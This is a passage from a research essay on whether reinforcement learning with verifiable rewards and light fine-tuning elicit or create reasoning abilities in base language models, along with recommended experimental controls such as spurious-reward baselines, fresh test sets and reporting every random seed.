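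*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt to have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found, for the same two models, that the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be correct.

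The disagreement may depend on who judges the reasoning. An automatic judge could reject sound but messy solutions, which base models probably write more often, while a human reader can check only a few. Checking a larger random sample from both models by hand would help settle the disagreement.

#### How reliable must a capability be?

Even if a model sometimes produces sound solutions, it may do so too rarely to count as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It would eventually write any given proof, but it would be silly to say it can prove theorems. Yue and colleagues accept this point and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical limits.

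*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the requirement explicit with two thresholds. A problem is out of reach if the model's chance of solving it is practically zero, and within its capability only if the chance exceeds a chosen level of reliability. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 60%. Whether this counts as a new capability depends only on the definition. By pass@1,024, the base model could already solve the problem, since it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, but with a reliability threshold of 50%, the model gained the capability through training.

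A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), tries to go beyond the base model's limits. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve in many attempts, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The paper reports gains in pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This shows that the base model's limits aren't fixed, but the teacher adds outside information, much as distillation does, so the result doesn't refute the claim that RLVR on its own mostly makes existing solutions more frequent.

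### When a light fine-tune fails

One success can show that a model has an ability or can easily gain it, but a failure only shows that one attempt didn't work. The definition of task complexity has the same asymmetry. Any working program sets an upper limit on how much information the task needs, but failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists, and no general procedure can compute the true minimum.

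The Llama experiments show that a failed training run can be misleading about what a model is able to learn. Someone who had seen only the Countdown runs without priming, or the runs that collapsed under a penalty for unboxed answers, might have wrongly concluded that Llama couldn't learn this kind of reasoning.

This matters for capability evaluations, in which developers or outside testers try to find out what a model could do, often before its release. Testers may fine-tune a model lightly to see whether a dangerous skill appears. Harding and Sharadin consider this a practical alternative to searching through many prompts, and suggest that the computation needed could indicate how hard the skill is to elicit. But a failed light fine-tune doesn't show that the skill is absent, so testers should report which methods they tried and how much data and computation they used. They could also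 run the same procedure on a similar model known to have the skill but not normally show it. If the procedure fails to bring out the skill there, the same failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the skill is absent.

Testers can also overestimate how dangerous a model is if its score rises because it has learned to box its answers or recall a leaked test.

Whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or confers it may not matter much when deciding whether to release a model's weights, because a malicious user who has them can fine-tune the model either way. The danger depends on how much easier the model makes a harmful task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* suggests measuring this as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. If the difference is small, releasing the weights adds little danger. The paper concedes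 that nobody can yet estimate the task's complexity without the model well.

### Controls for a claim of elicitation

Researchers who want to show that fine-tuning has elicited a general ability should first repeat the experiment on several model families. The models should be similar in size and at the same stage of training, and each should get training settings that suit it. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math shouldn't count as two families, and at least one family should have open training data, as OLMo does.

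Shao and colleagues recommend a spurious-reward baseline, which shows how much of a gain depends on the content of the reward. On MATH-500, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. SFT needs a different baseline, such as training on randomly chosen solutions that are as long as the curated ones. When Huang and Guo used a version of this control, LIMO's apparent advantage from curation disappeared.

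The test problems should be newer than the model, so that it can't have memorised them. The test should also have several hundred problems, far more than an AIME exam. Open-ended answers are better than multiple choice or small whole numbers, especially if the study reports pass@k.

Before any training, researchers should look for the prompt that works best for the base model. They should choose it on separate problems, to avoid fitting it to the test, and search just as hard for the trained model's best prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions under which it does best, so using one prompt for every model may be unfair.

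Finally, the study should repeat each experiment with several random seeds and report every run. Morris and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but that can still mislead when gains are rare and large. In one of the OLMo 2 experiments with random rewards, a single run out of 16 gained 66.5 points and the rest gained almost nothing on average. A team that had done only three of those runs would have had about a one-in-five chance of including the exceptional one and reporting an average gain of about 22 points. Otherwise, it would probably have reported almost no gain.
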